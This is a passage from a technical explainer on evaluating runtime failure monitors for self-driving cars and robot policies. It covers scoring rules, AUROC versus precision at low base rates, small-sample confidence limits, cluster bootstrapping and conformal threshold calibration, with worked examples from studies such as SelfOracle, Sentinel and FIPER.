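But in this game, a one-step warning comes too late to act on, however accurate it is. OATML (2019), the Oxford research group that ran the experiment, explains that a jump can take about five steps to end in the lava and that the agent can't change where it lands once it is in the air. The minimum horizon should therefore come from the physics of the task. For these jumps, it is at least five steps plus the time a person or a fallback needs to respond.

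Even with a ten-step horizon, alarms that come too late to be useful can count as hits if the horizon includes every step up to the catastrophe. One fall then produces up to ten positive cases, about half of them after the agent has left the ground, so a monitor can get many of them right without ever warning before the jump. SelfOracle's reaction period avoids this by leaving out the last frames before a crash.

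### Scoring whole episodes

Many robot failures have no moment of impact to count back from. For example, a robot that has to close a box may run out of time with one lid still open. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores each run as a whole. A failed run is a hit if the monitor raises an alarm at any step, and the first alarm gives the detection time. A successful run is a correct silence only if the monitor never raises an alarm. Agia's later dissertation uses the same definitions and applies them by replaying logged runs through each monitor.

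Both works use a monitor called Sentinel. The policy it monitors repeatedly plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first few and plans again. One part of Sentinel compares each new plan with the previous one where they overlap, because large changes suggest the policy is behaving erratically. The other part uses a vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images, to check from a video of the run so far whether the robot is still making progress.

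On a real robot that had to push a chair under a table, Agia and colleagues tested 10 failed and 10 successful runs.

| Monitor | Failed runs with an alarm | Successful runs with an alarm | Mean detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing plans | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| Checking the video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both (Sentinel) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

With so few runs, one different outcome would change a rate by 10 percentage points. The combined monitor caught failures that each part missed, but the table can't show whether any alarm came early enough to prevent a failure.

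In the simulated box-closing task, the robots had 24 seconds to close three lids. On boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the video check caught 69% of failures, after 21 seconds on average. These alarms count as hits, just as alarms after five seconds would, but they left only about three seconds to rescue the run. Even that time would be no use if the robot had already knocked the box out of reach.

Agia and colleagues acknowledge that Sentinel is designed to detect failures as they occur rather than predict them. Whole-episode scoring suits that purpose, since the outcome of a run is usually clear even when the moment of failure isn't. But it can't show that alarms come before failures unless the tester also compares each detection time with the moment the run went wrong. Whole-episode scoring also gives longer runs more chances to contain an alarm, which can inflate recall if failed runs last longer.

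### The same log under two rules

The choice of rule can reverse a monitor's results. Take the invented recording from earlier, with its crash at frame 231, and add a safe lap of 381 frames. At ten frames per second, the monitor raises these alarms:

- In the crashed lap, it raises a brief alarm at frames 40–44, when the car passes through a shadow, and a longer one at frames 200–260.
- In the safe lap, it raises a brief alarm at frames 100–104.

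Under SelfOracle's rules, the crashed lap has seven normal windows and one anomalous window, and the safe lap has ten normal windows.

| | SelfOracle's windows | Whole episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed lap | 1 miss, 1 false alarm, 6 correct silences | Hit |
| Safe lap | 1 false alarm, 9 correct silences | False alarm |
| Recall | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| False alarm rate | 2 of 17 (0.12) | 1 of 1 |

Scoring by window makes the monitor seem to raise few alarms but be useless for predicting crashes. Scoring by whole episode gives it a hit on every crash, but also a false alarm on every safe lap. The alarm triggered by the shadow at frame 40 is a false alarm when scored by window, but when scored by episode it makes the lap a hit, with a detection time 19 seconds before the crash.

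The alarm at frame 200 looks more like a real warning, since it begins 3.1 seconds before the crash. Under SelfOracle's rules it doesn't count, because it falls in the reaction period. With a reaction period of 20 frames instead of 50, the anomalous window would move to frames 181–210 and the miss would become a hit. The shorter period would be the better choice for a car that can brake by itself within two seconds, but not for one that relies on a distracted driver. A tester should choose the reaction period before looking at the alarms, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that makes the monitor look good.

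### Failures that begin gradually

Surgical robots often fail over several seconds. A gripper may grip a needle badly, carry it for a while and then drop it. The tester has to decide whether the failure began with the bad grip, the first slip or the drop. Researchers call the chosen moment the *failure onset*.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, asked three people to mark the onset of each failure and averaged their times. They did this separately for a fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist, because a failure may become visible in one view before the other. For failures they induced in simulation, they kept the original labels.

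Huang and colleagues use almost the reverse of SelfOracle's rule. A failed run counts as a hit only if the score is above the threshold at least once at or after the onset. They report earlier alarms separately and don't count them as detections. Any alarm in a successful run is false. The rule prevents a chance alarm at the start of a run from counting as a detection, but it also excludes a brief early alarm that correctly signals trouble.

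The monitor learned from successful demonstrations how the camera view normally changes in response to the robot's commands, and it gives a high score when the view changes unexpectedly. Huang and colleagues tested it on four tasks, two in simulation and two on a real surgical robot working with artificial tissue. With the wrist camera, it detected 306 of 320 failures (95.6%) and raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful runs (2.5%).

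The researchers deliberately caused most of the failures, 230 in all, for example by opening the gripper or covering the camera view with simulated blood. The monitor detected 98.7% of these and 87.8% of the 90 failures that the policy produced by itself. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how well the monitor would detect the policy's own mistakes.

Alarms came 0.98 seconds after the onset on average, but the delay varied with the kind of failure. It was 0.07 seconds for simulated blood on the camera, which appears suddenly, and 3.44 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar position. With a one-second delay, the robot may still have time to stop before it drops the needle if the onset marks a bad grip, but not if the onset marks the drop itself.

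Averaging the annotators' times can also change how an alarm is scored. Suppose they choose 4.0, 4.5 and 6.5 seconds, which gives an onset of 5.0 seconds. A brief alarm at 4.8 seconds then counts as early and earns no credit, although two of the three annotators thought the failure had already begun. It would count if it continued past 5.0 seconds. Testers could measure the effect of averaging by rescoring the monitor with the earliest and latest of the three times.

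Some researchers set the onset of a failure by a fixed rule instead of human judgement. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) divides each task into phases, such as grasping a bowl. The onset is the earlier of two times: the last time the robot drops the object, and the deadline for the first phase it never reaches. The deadline is the step by which a fixed share of successful runs had reached that phase. For example, if the share is 90% and nine out of ten successful runs have grasped the bowl by step 80, a run in which the robot never grasps it has its onset no later than step 80.

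Anyone can repeat this calculation and get the same answer, which is an advantage over human annotation. But the deadline marks when success was overdue, which may be later than when something went wrong. Suppose the deadline is step 80, the robot pushes the bowl out of reach at step 20, and the monitor raises an alarm at step 30. The alarm appears to come 50 steps early, although it came 10 steps after the failure. The paper also requires the score to stay above the threshold for three frames before an alarm counts, so that one noisy frame can't trigger it.

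*ReAP* instead uses a vision-language model to estimate the onset. The model first looks at 23 moments from a failed run of 535 frames and picks an approximate time. It then looks at every third frame within 30 frames of that estimate. This makes labeling many runs practical, but the second step can't correct a first estimate that is wrong by more than 30 frames.

The researchers then measure how far each first alarm comes before or after the onset, as a share of the run's length:

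(onset time − time of first alarm) / length of run

A positive value means that the alarm came before the onset. The value is averaged over the failed runs that the monitor detected, and ReAP's average is positive for both policies tested. On one of these policies, the monitors that warned earlier than ReAP also raised many more false alarms, and those with slightly higher balanced accuracy than ReAP raised their alarms after the onset on average.

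The average can be positive even when most alarms come late. If one alarm comes early by 40% of the run's length and three come late by 10% each, the average is +2.5%. The average also leaves out every failure that the monitor missed. To measure how often the monitor gives useful warning, a tester can count the failures with an alarm early enough before the onset for the fallback to work, and divide by all the failures in the log.

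## How strong is the association, and how many crashes does it take to tell?

A monitor can look very different depending on which statistic is used to summarise how closely its alarms and crashes are related. For SelfOracle's variational autoencoder on the DAVE-2 recordings, Stocco and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.902 and a precision of 0.329. The first looks excellent and the second poor, but both are correct because they measure different things. Both are also estimated from a limited number of crashes.

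| Statistic | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | How often a failing case outscores a safe one | How rare failures are |
| Precision | Share of alarms that came before a failure | Failures without an alarm |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | Roughly, average precision across all levels of recall | How much of the result comes from the base rate |
| F₃ score | Precision and recall combined, with more weight on recall | Whether a permanent alarm would score as well |
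| False alarm rate at fixed recall | False alarms needed to catch, say, 80% of failures | Performance at other thresholds |
| Lead time | How long before the failure the alarm came | Failures without an alarm |

### Precision when crashes are rare

Recall depends only on the failures, and the false alarm rate only on the safe cases. Adding more safe driving of the same kind to a log therefore changes neither, but it lowers precision because it adds false alarms without adding hits. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation. If r is the recall, f the false alarm rate and π the base rate, then

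precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The top of the fraction is the share of all cases that are hits, and the bottom is the share of all cases with an alarm. In the DAVE-2 test, recall was 0.760 and the false alarm rate was 0.134. Of the 2,470 windows counted, 196 came just before a crash, so the base rate was 7.9%:

0.760 × 0.079 / (0.760 × 0.079 + 0.134 × 0.921) = 0.33

This crash rate is far too high for a car on a real road. Suppose instead that one window in 10,000 comes before a crash, which at three seconds per window still means a crash about every eight hours. With the same recall and false alarm rate, precision falls to 0.00057, so only about one alarm in 1,760 is right. The monitor separates dangerous windows from safe ones as well as before, because an alarm still multiplies the odds of a crash by r/f, or 5.7. Precision is low because the odds before an alarm are only about 1 in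 10,000.

The real figure would probably be somewhat better, since most driving takes place in ordinary conditions, where this monitor's false alarm rate was 4.2%. But even at that rate, only about one alarm in 550 would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in about 13,000 safe windows, or about 11 hours of driving. Whether a lower precision is acceptable depends on what the alarm triggers. A car could ease off the accelerator unnecessarily hundreds of times without much harm, but a driver who had to take the wheel that often would soon ignore the alarm.

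Precision also depends on how a tester counts windows. SelfOracle's rules seem to have left out roughly 2,000 repeated false alarms. Including them would lower the DAVE-2 precision from 33% to about 6%. For comparison, 4.4% of all windows come before a crash.

### An AUROC of 0.90 with a precision-recall area of 0.35

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold is lowered. For the DAVE-2 monitor, the area under this curve is 0.354, far below its AUROC of 0.902.

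The AUROC compares pairs of one crash window and one safe window, and the crash window gets the higher score in about 90% of them. But the log contains almost 12 safe windows for every crash window. A threshold that raises an alarm on 10% of the safe windows produces 227 false alarms, so even if the monitor caught all 196 crash windows at that threshold, its precision would be only 0.46.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that a monitor guessing at random has a precision-recall area equal to the base rate, whereas its AUROC is always 0.5. The precision-recall area of 0.354 should therefore be compared with the base rate of about 0.08. They argue that when positive cases are rare, precision-recall curves give a better idea than ROC curves of how a classifier will perform, because people easily overlook how many errors a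 low false alarm rate can produce.

However, precision-recall areas from different logs are hard to compare. For the Chauffeur driving network, the same type of monitor had a higher AUROC (0.951) but a lower precision-recall area (0.242). Only 2.9% of the Chauffeur windows came before a crash, so 0.242 is about eight times what guessing would achieve, while 0.354 is about four and a half times. In the spacecraft benchmark, Mittag and colleagues pair every score from a faulty run with one from a clean run, which fixes the base rate at 50%. Guessing would therefore score 0.5, compared with their best detector's average area of 0.851.

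### Weighing misses, false alarms and late alarms

Grewal and colleagues rank driving monitors by a score called F₃:

F₃ = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

In counts, the F3 score is 10TP / (10TP + 9FN + FP), so one miss counts as much as nine false alarms. Recall gets the heavier weight because a missed crash is much more serious than a needless alarm. That is reasonable, but the factor of nine is a convention and isn't based on how much harm a crash or an interruption actually does.

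The weighting also favours monitors that raise alarms most of the time. If a fifth of cases come before a crash, a permanent alarm has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.2 and an F₃ of 0.71. In extreme weather, Grewal and colleagues' best Monte Carlo dropout monitor also scored 0.71, with a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.22. Whether this is better than a permanent alarm depends on the base rate, so testers who report F₃ should also report the permanent alarm's score.

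Another approach is to fix the recall that safety requires and measure the false alarm rate at that recall. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* for a simulated robot arm that follows written instructions. Two of their scores measure how much the robot's planned actions change, one when the instruction is reworded and the other when the camera image is slightly altered. In 500 runs with 51 failures, scored over the first five planning steps, rewording had an AUROC of 0.600 and altering the image had one of 0.512. But at 80% recall, altering the image gave fewer false alarms, in 64.1% of successful runs compared with 67.5% for rewording. Neither is much better than guessing, which would give false alarms in 80% of successful runs.

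Lead time needs similar care, because recall usually falls when the alarm has to come earlier. Grewal and colleagues measured recall one, two and three seconds before a failure. The table shows averages over three sets of tests.

| Monitor | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% | 99% | 84% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 98% | 95% | 83% |
| SelfOracle's autoencoder | 94% | 79% | 64% |

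They cite earlier work suggesting that three seconds is enough to avoid a failure at the simulator's speed of 30 mph. The last column is therefore the safest guide to how many failures these monitors could help prevent. The first column overstates how well all three would work with a fallback that needs the full three seconds.

An average delay can also be misleading. Mittag and colleagues measure the delay from the start of a fault to the first alarm, or to the last step of the run if no alarm comes. Suppose a fault begins at step 166 of each 500-step run, and a detector raises an alarm 5 steps later in 19 runs but misses the fault in one. The average delay is then about 21 steps, though no alarm took longer than 5. The median delay and the number of misses would describe this detector better.

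### What 14 crashes can show

Suppose a monitor gives a timely alarm before all 14 crashes in a log. Its measured recall is 100%, but a monitor with a true recall of 90% would also catch all 14 about 23% of the time, since 0.9¹⁴ = 0.23. To find a lower limit, the tester looks for the recall at which 14 hits out of 14 would happen only 5% of the time:

r¹⁴ = 0.05, so r = 0.81

From this log, we can therefore be 95% confident that recall is above about 81%. (A two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end, has a lower limit of 77%.) This assumes that the 14 crashes are independent. If the car left the road 14 times on the same bend, the evidence is much weaker.

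Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial has a side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a simple formula that works at any confidence level. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut for samples above 30, called the rule of three. If an event never happens in n cases, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. If the event is a missed crash, a tester needs about 60 crashes without a miss to support a recall above 95%, and about 300 for a recall above 99%.

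A small number of failures also makes the AUROC unreliable. If a score has nothing to do with failure, its AUROC still varies around 0.5 by chance. For F failed runs and S successful ones, with no tied scores, the variance is

(F + S + 1) / (12FS)

With 14 failures and 486 successes, a score unrelated to failure will have an AUROC between about 0.35 and 0.65 in 95% of tests. Collecting another 50,000 successful runs would barely narrow that range, because when successes are plentiful the variance of the AUROC is close to 1/(12F), where F is the number of failures. A log of months of safe driving can therefore contain too few failures to test the score. With 51 failures and 449 successes, the range narrows to between 0.42 and 0.58.

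### Many windows, few episodes

These calculations treat every case as independent, but windows from the same episode share road, weather and driving errors. If one window has a high score, the next one probably does too. Counting them separately makes the result look more certain than it is.

The *design effect* measures how much this matters. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, which deals with patients grouped by medical practice, gives the formula:

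design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of windows per episode, and ρ is the correlation between windows from the same episode, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. With 20 windows per episode and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. An average, such as the share of windows with an alarm, then has 10.5 times the variance it would have if the windows were independent, and its confidence interval is about 3.2 times as wide.

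For 50 such episodes, the log's 1,000 windows contain about as much information as 95 independent ones. Adding episodes would help far more than cutting the same episodes into 200 windows each, which would raise that number to only about 100, even if ρ stayed the same.

For an AUROC, it is easier to measure the uncertainty by resampling whole episodes, a method called the *cluster bootstrap*. For a log of K episodes, the steps are:

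1. Draw K episodes at random from the log, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep every window of each episode drawn, and calculate the AUROC.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, tested this method on simulated repeat blood tests, with six samples from each of 100 animals. When samples from the same animal were strongly related, 95% intervals from resampling single samples contained the true AUROC only 55% to 82% of the time. Resampling whole animals raised this to about 94%. When the samples were almost unrelated, both methods worked well. Driving logs often have far more than six windows per episode, so intervals from resampling single windows could miss the true AUROC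 even more often.

An AUROC estimate can be very uncertain when a few individuals supply all the positive cases. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports an AUROC of 0.71 for one blood disorder, but the 21 positive records came from only four patients, and resampling by patient gave an interval from 0.43 to 0.99. A log in which 21 crash windows come from four episodes would have the same problem.

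The bootstrap can't replace the earlier calculation for 14 hits out of 14. Every resample would contain only hits, so the interval for recall would run from 100% to 100%.

Episodes of the same task can also have related outcomes. A robot may do well at picking up a bowl next to a plate and badly when the bowl is in a drawer, so a tester who runs each of ten tasks 25 times still learns little about an eleventh. Li and colleagues found that rewording the instruction lowered one policy's success rate by 38 percentage points across ten tasks. Resampling episodes gave an interval of 31 to 45 points. Resampling tasks first, then episodes within each task, gave a wider interval of 22 to 53 points.

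A tester who wants to claim that a monitor will work on new tasks needs the wider, task-level interval. Li and colleagues report task-level intervals for success rates but not for their monitors. The AUROC of 0.600 for reworded instructions has an episode-level interval of 0.512 to 0.683. This barely excludes chance (0.5) and might include it if they resampled tasks as well.

### No effect or too little data?

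Li and colleagues first tested their scores in scenes like those used in training, where the robot failed in only 14 of 500 runs. Every confidence interval for the AUROC included 0.5, the value expected by chance. They call this "an absence of power, not a null", meaning that the test had too few failures to detect a modest association. They then used runs with an extra mug in the scene, which produced 51 failures. The table gives each score's AUROC over the first five planning steps.

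| What the score measures | 14 failures | 51 failures (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of rewording the instruction | 0.480 | 0.600 (0.512–0.683) |
| Effect of altering the camera image | 0.444 | 0.512 (0.436–0.590) |
| Effect of adding noise inside the network | 0.539 | 0.509 (0.428–0.589) |
| Change from the previous plan | 0.629 | 0.524 (0.430–0.622) |

Anyone choosing a monitor based on the first test would have picked the change from the previous plan and rejected rewording. In the second test, rewording did best and the other three were close to chance. The extra mug may explain some of the difference, but with 14 failures, chance alone could easily produce a ranking like the first test's.

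Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned medical researchers against treating a non-significant result as proof that a treatment doesn't work. Testers can easily make the same mistake with a monitor. If its true AUROC is 0.60, a test with 14 failures will give a non-significant result about three times in four. To detect the association 80% of the time, a tester needs roughly 65 failures, assuming plenty of successful runs and no clustering. For a true AUROC of 0.70, about 16 are enough.

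Showing that a monitor has no useful association with failure requires a different test. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends several methods, including equivalence tests, in which the researcher first decides which effects are too small to matter. For example, a tester might decide that any AUROC between 0.40 and 0.60 is useless. With 51 failures, the intervals for altering the image and adding noise both fall inside that range, which is decent evidence that neither is useful this early in a run. The interval for the change from the previous plan extends to 0.622, so it remains unclear whether that measure is useful.

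### Producing more failures

Grewal and colleagues used only driving networks that could complete several laps in sunshine without leaving the road, so they had to create failures. They got 265 by running networks in rain, snow, fog and darkness, and by using *mutants*, deliberately faulty versions of the network that sometimes left the road in sunshine.

Harder conditions raise both the base rate of failure and the precision of the alarms. When Li and colleagues added an extra mug, the failure rate rose from 2.8% to 10.2%. At 80% recall, the rewording score would have a precision of about 12% at the higher rate and 3% at the lower one. A tester can use Bayes' rule to adjust the precision to the failure rate expected in real use.

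However, the correction is valid only if recall and the false alarm rate stay the same, and they may not. SelfOracle's autoencoder caught 95% of the failures in extreme weather but only 57% of the mutants' failures, probably because the mutants were driving in familiar sunshine. A test that used only bad weather would greatly overstate the autoencoder's recall for a car with a badly trained network, so it helps to create failures in several ways and report recall separately for each.

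Rare-event sampling also tracks how much more common the tester has made each condition. In *importance sampling*, each run's weight is the probability of its conditions in real use divided by their probability in the test. Suppose it rains heavily in 1% of real drives but in half of 1,000 test drives. Each rainy drive then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each dry one 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Suppose also that the car crashes 100 times in the rain and once in the dry, and that the monitor catches 90 of the rainy crashes but misses the dry one.

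| | Crashes caught | All crashes | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 90 | 101 | 0.89 |
| Weighted | 90 × 0.02 = 1.80 | 100 × 0.02 + 1.98 = 3.98 | 0.45 |

The weighted figure is the better estimate of recall in real use, but it is very uncertain because the single dry crash counts as much as 99 rainy ones. If the monitor had caught that crash, the estimate would have been 0.95. The test has plenty of crashes overall but too few in dry weather.

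Adversarial search looks for failures directly. Stocco and colleagues describe a program called AsFault, which changes and recombines pieces of road to find layouts on which a self-driving car leaves its lane as often as possible. This can reveal kinds of crash that a monitor misses. But nobody knows how often such roads occur in real life, so testers usually have no sound way to weight the results, and the share of these crashes that the monitor catches can't be taken as its recall in ordinary use. A search may also find fifty slight variations on one difficult bend. A tester should resample those as one group, since together they may provide little more information than a single crash.

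With any of these methods, the tester also needs successful runs under the same hard conditions. If all the crashes happen in snow and all the safe runs in sunshine, a monitor can get a perfect AUROC just by detecting snow.

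## Can a threshold be set from successful runs alone?

Successful runs are enough to limit how often a monitor raises false alarms, but not to ensure that it catches failures. Many robotics researchers still set thresholds from successful runs alone, because successes are much easier to collect than failures. They usually use *conformal calibration*, which places the threshold near the top of the scores from successful runs and provides a mathematical guarantee on the false alarm rate.

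### Calibrating on 19 successful runs

The tester first chooses α, the largest acceptable share of successful runs with a false alarm. The steps are then:

1. Collect n successful runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Write down the highest score in each run.
3. Sort these n maxima from smallest to largest.
4. Take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
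5. In later runs, raise an alarm as soon as the score exceeds the threshold.

With n = 19 and α = 0.05, k is 0.95 × 20 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima. A new successful run gets a false alarm only if its maximum is higher than all 19. If the new run is of the same kind as the others, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so the probability of a false alarm is 1/20, or 5%. Ties can only lower this probability. The argument works for any score, whatever its distribution.

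The guarantee covers the whole run because the threshold is set from each run's maximum score. Setting the threshold so that 5% of single time steps exceed it would cause many more false alarms. If each run had 20 independent steps, 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% of successful runs would contain at least one false alarm.

The lowest false alarm rate that n successful runs can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), or 9.1% for 10 runs. At α = 0.05, the formula sets the threshold for those 10 runs at the 11th smallest of 10 maxima, which doesn't exist.

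The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 19 runs the tester could have collected. An unlucky set contains only runs with low scores, which puts the threshold too low. The actual false alarm rate will exceed 10% if all 19 maxima fall below the level that one successful run in ten exceeds. The chance of this is 0.9¹⁹ = 0.135, so about one tester in seven would get at least twice the intended rate. With 199 runs, the actual rate would usually be between about 2% and 8%.

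### What the guarantee leaves out

The calculation uses no failed runs, so the guarantee doesn't cover any level of recall. A monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy it, raising an alarm in about 5% of both successful and failed runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* acknowledges this limit and notes that a similar result for failures would require failure data.

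A score can rank runs very well and still almost never trigger an alarm. Suppose 18 of the 19 calibration runs have maxima between 1 and 3, but one reaches 10 because somebody walked past the camera. Ten failed runs have maxima between 4 and 8. Failed runs outscore successful ones in 18 of 19 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.95. But the threshold is 10, so the monitor catches none of the failures. With α = 0.10, the threshold would be the 18th smallest maximum, which is at most 3, and the monitor would catch all ten. Reports should therefore give recall at the calibrated threshold as well as the AUROC. A tester who switches to α = 0.10 after seeing these failures needs new runs to measure how well the monitor works.

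The guarantee also does not hold when new runs differ in kind from the calibration runs, for example because the lighting, the task or the policy has changed. Nor does it hold when the monitor was trained on the calibration runs, because its scores on those runs then tend to be lower than on new ones, which makes the threshold too low. FIPER, the monitor introduced in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, uses one set of successful runs for both training and calibration. The paper says that the proof strictly requires separate sets but that sharing one worked well in practice.

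### Tests with robot policies

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, such as fitting a square nut onto a peg, and two real ones, folding a towel and wiping up a spill. The paper compared several scores, including the novelty detector logpZO, with two existing monitors, STAC and PCA-kmeans. STAC, which is part of Sentinel, compares successive plans. PCA-kmeans measures the distance from an observation to the nearest cluster of training observations.

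logpZO was among the three best methods in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation. However, half of those comparisons use a weighted accuracy that multiplies recall by the share of runs that *succeeded*. On one task, moving a can, the policy succeeded in 98% of runs, so a permanent alarm would score 0.98. Balanced accuracy, which gives a permanent alarm 0.5, is the safer guide.

FIPER combines the novelty score RND-OE with action-chunk entropy (ACE), which measures how widely plans scatter when many are sampled for the same observation. It adds up each score over a short window and raises an alarm only when both sums are too high. The tests covered sorting blocks, stacking blocks and Push-T in simulation, and folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair with real robots. FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 0.78, compared with 0.69 for logpZO, 0.68 for STAC, 0.62 for a novelty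 detector that also scores the actions, and 0.61 for PCA-kmeans. The margin varied widely between tasks. FIPER reached 0.96 on the chair, but PCA-kmeans did slightly better at stacking and logpZO at sorting.

Römer and colleagues measure the disagreement between two copies of a policy, a score they call *velocity-field disagreement* (VFD). They calibrated VFD and four other monitors the same way, setting each threshold at the 90% quantile of the maximum scores from successful runs.

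Training a second copy of a large policy takes a lot of compute. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a single policy and estimates how much its planned actions would change if the weights in its last layer took other plausible values. The policy turns random noise into a plan in T small steps. An earlier method, BayesDiff, in effect redraws the weights at each step. The resulting deviations, each of size about 1/T, then partly cancel. Their total variance is about T × (1/T)² = 1/T, so the reported uncertainty shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. Coherent Moment Propagation (CoMP) keeps the same weights throughout, so the deviations add up to about T × 1/T = 1 and the variance doesn't shrink.

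Conformal calibration would correct a score that was only too small, because the calibration scores would be too small by the same factor. But BayesDiff also ranks observations in the wrong order, which no threshold can correct. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues tested BayesDiff and CoMP on the observations that a large reference ensemble ranked as most and least uncertain. BayesDiff put at most 40% of them in the right group, compared with 77% to 93% for CoMP.

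CoMP was tested for failure detection on three simulated tasks with shifted starting positions and on nine household tasks that the policy hadn't trained on. The baselines were BayesDiff and four other uncertainty scores, including a version of VFD that varies only the last layer. On the household tasks, the better of two CoMP variants had a balanced accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.77 for the best baseline and 0.63 for BayesDiff. On the other three tasks, it reached 0.77, level with the best single-network baseline but below the 0.83 of VFD with two separately trained policies. CoMP needed 1.85 seconds of computing per decision on the household tasks, which would shorten any warning.

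| | Successful runs for calibration | Test runs | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect, simulated | 97–989 per task | 125–2,000 per setting | 0.76 (best score in each setting) |
| FAIL-Detect, real | 17–30 per setting | 20 or 50 per setting | 0.74 (best score in each setting) |
| FIPER | 50 per simulated task, 10 per real task | Five tasks | 0.78 |
| VFD | 20 per simulated task, 10 per real task | 200, 1,800 and 152 | 0.72 |
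| CoMP | 20 per task | 350 per task on three tasks, 50 on nine | 0.77 and 0.79 |

The last column can't rank the four systems because the policies, tasks and changes in conditions differ.

Several of these calibration sets are too small to guarantee the target false alarm rates. FIPER averages its results over targets from 1% to 10%, but 10 real runs cannot guarantee a rate below 9.1%. CoMP averages its results over the same targets, and its 20 runs cannot guarantee a rate below 4.8%. For some real-robot thresholds, FAIL-Detect used as few as 12 runs in the final step, which cannot guarantee a rate below 7.7%, although the target was 5%. FAIL-Detect also reports that changing α made little difference on the real robot because so few runs were available.

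The 90% quantile used for VFD has a milder problem. If it is the 18th smallest of 20 maxima, the expected false alarm rate is 3/21, or 14%, rather than 10%. The conformal formula would use the 19th smallest, which gives an expected rate of 2/21, or 9.5%.

### Thresholds that change during a run

A score may normally be higher while a robot grasps an object than while it moves through empty space. A constant threshold has to allow for the highest normal score, so it may miss a suspicious rise in a quiet part of the task. FAIL-Detect therefore uses a threshold that varies with time:

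threshold at step t = μₜ + h × sₜ

The tester uses the first part of the calibration set to compute μₜ, the average score at step t, and sₜ, a measure of normal spread. For each run in the second part, the tester finds the largest amount by which the score exceeds μₜ, in units of sₜ, and then sets h to the 1 − α quantile of these amounts. Because each amount is a maximum over the whole run, the guarantee still covers the whole run if the second part contains enough runs.

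A threshold of this kind can make detection much faster. When Xu and colleagues used one with STAC on the square-nut task, its average detection time fell from step 352 to step 119. Successful runs took 151 steps on average, so STAC's original alarms came far too late to be useful.

A simpler alternative takes a separate quantile at every time step. It gives no guarantee for the whole run, because each step is another chance to exceed the threshold. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* compares all three kinds, again averaging over targets from 1% to 10%:

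| FIPER's threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 13% |
| Varying, with a whole-run guarantee | 72% | 16% |
| Separate quantile at each step | 91% | 35% |

FIPER's main results use the last kind, so the guarantee proved in the paper doesn't apply to them. Even the first two rows exceed the targets, probably because many of the test runs took place in altered conditions.

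FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores are high. Both can't be high more often than one of them is, so the original limit on false alarms still holds. If either score alone could trigger the alarm, the limit would double. To keep it at 5%, a tester would have to calibrate each score at 2.5%, which takes at least 39 successful runs.

### Giving less credit for late alarms

Balanced accuracy gives an alarm in the last second of a failed run as much credit as one in the first. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* therefore proposes *timestep-wise accuracy* (TWA), which the VFD and CoMP studies also report:

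TWA = ½ × [(1/F) × Σ(1 − dᵢ) + share of successful runs without an alarm]

Here F is the number of failed runs, and the sum covers the failures that the monitor caught. The time of the first alarm, dᵢ, is scaled from 0 at the start to 1 at the end of the longest run. Suppose a monitor catches 8 of 10 failures, each at dᵢ = 0.5, and gives no alarm in 90% of successful runs. Its balanced accuracy is 0.85, but its TWA is (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.65.

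A monitor scores 0.5 if it never raises an alarm, if it raises one at the first step of every run, or if it identifies every failure perfectly but only at the last step.

TWA can change which monitor looks best. On the real robot arm, VFD caught 60% of failures, on average about halfway through the run, and raised false alarms in 13% of successful runs. logpZO caught 90% of failures, on average 14% of the way through, but raised false alarms in 51% of successful runs. VFD had the higher balanced accuracy (0.73 against 0.70), while logpZO had the higher TWA (0.64 against 0.58). Someone watching a robot near a patient might prefer logpZO, but its false alarms would probably make it unusable for a warehouse manager.

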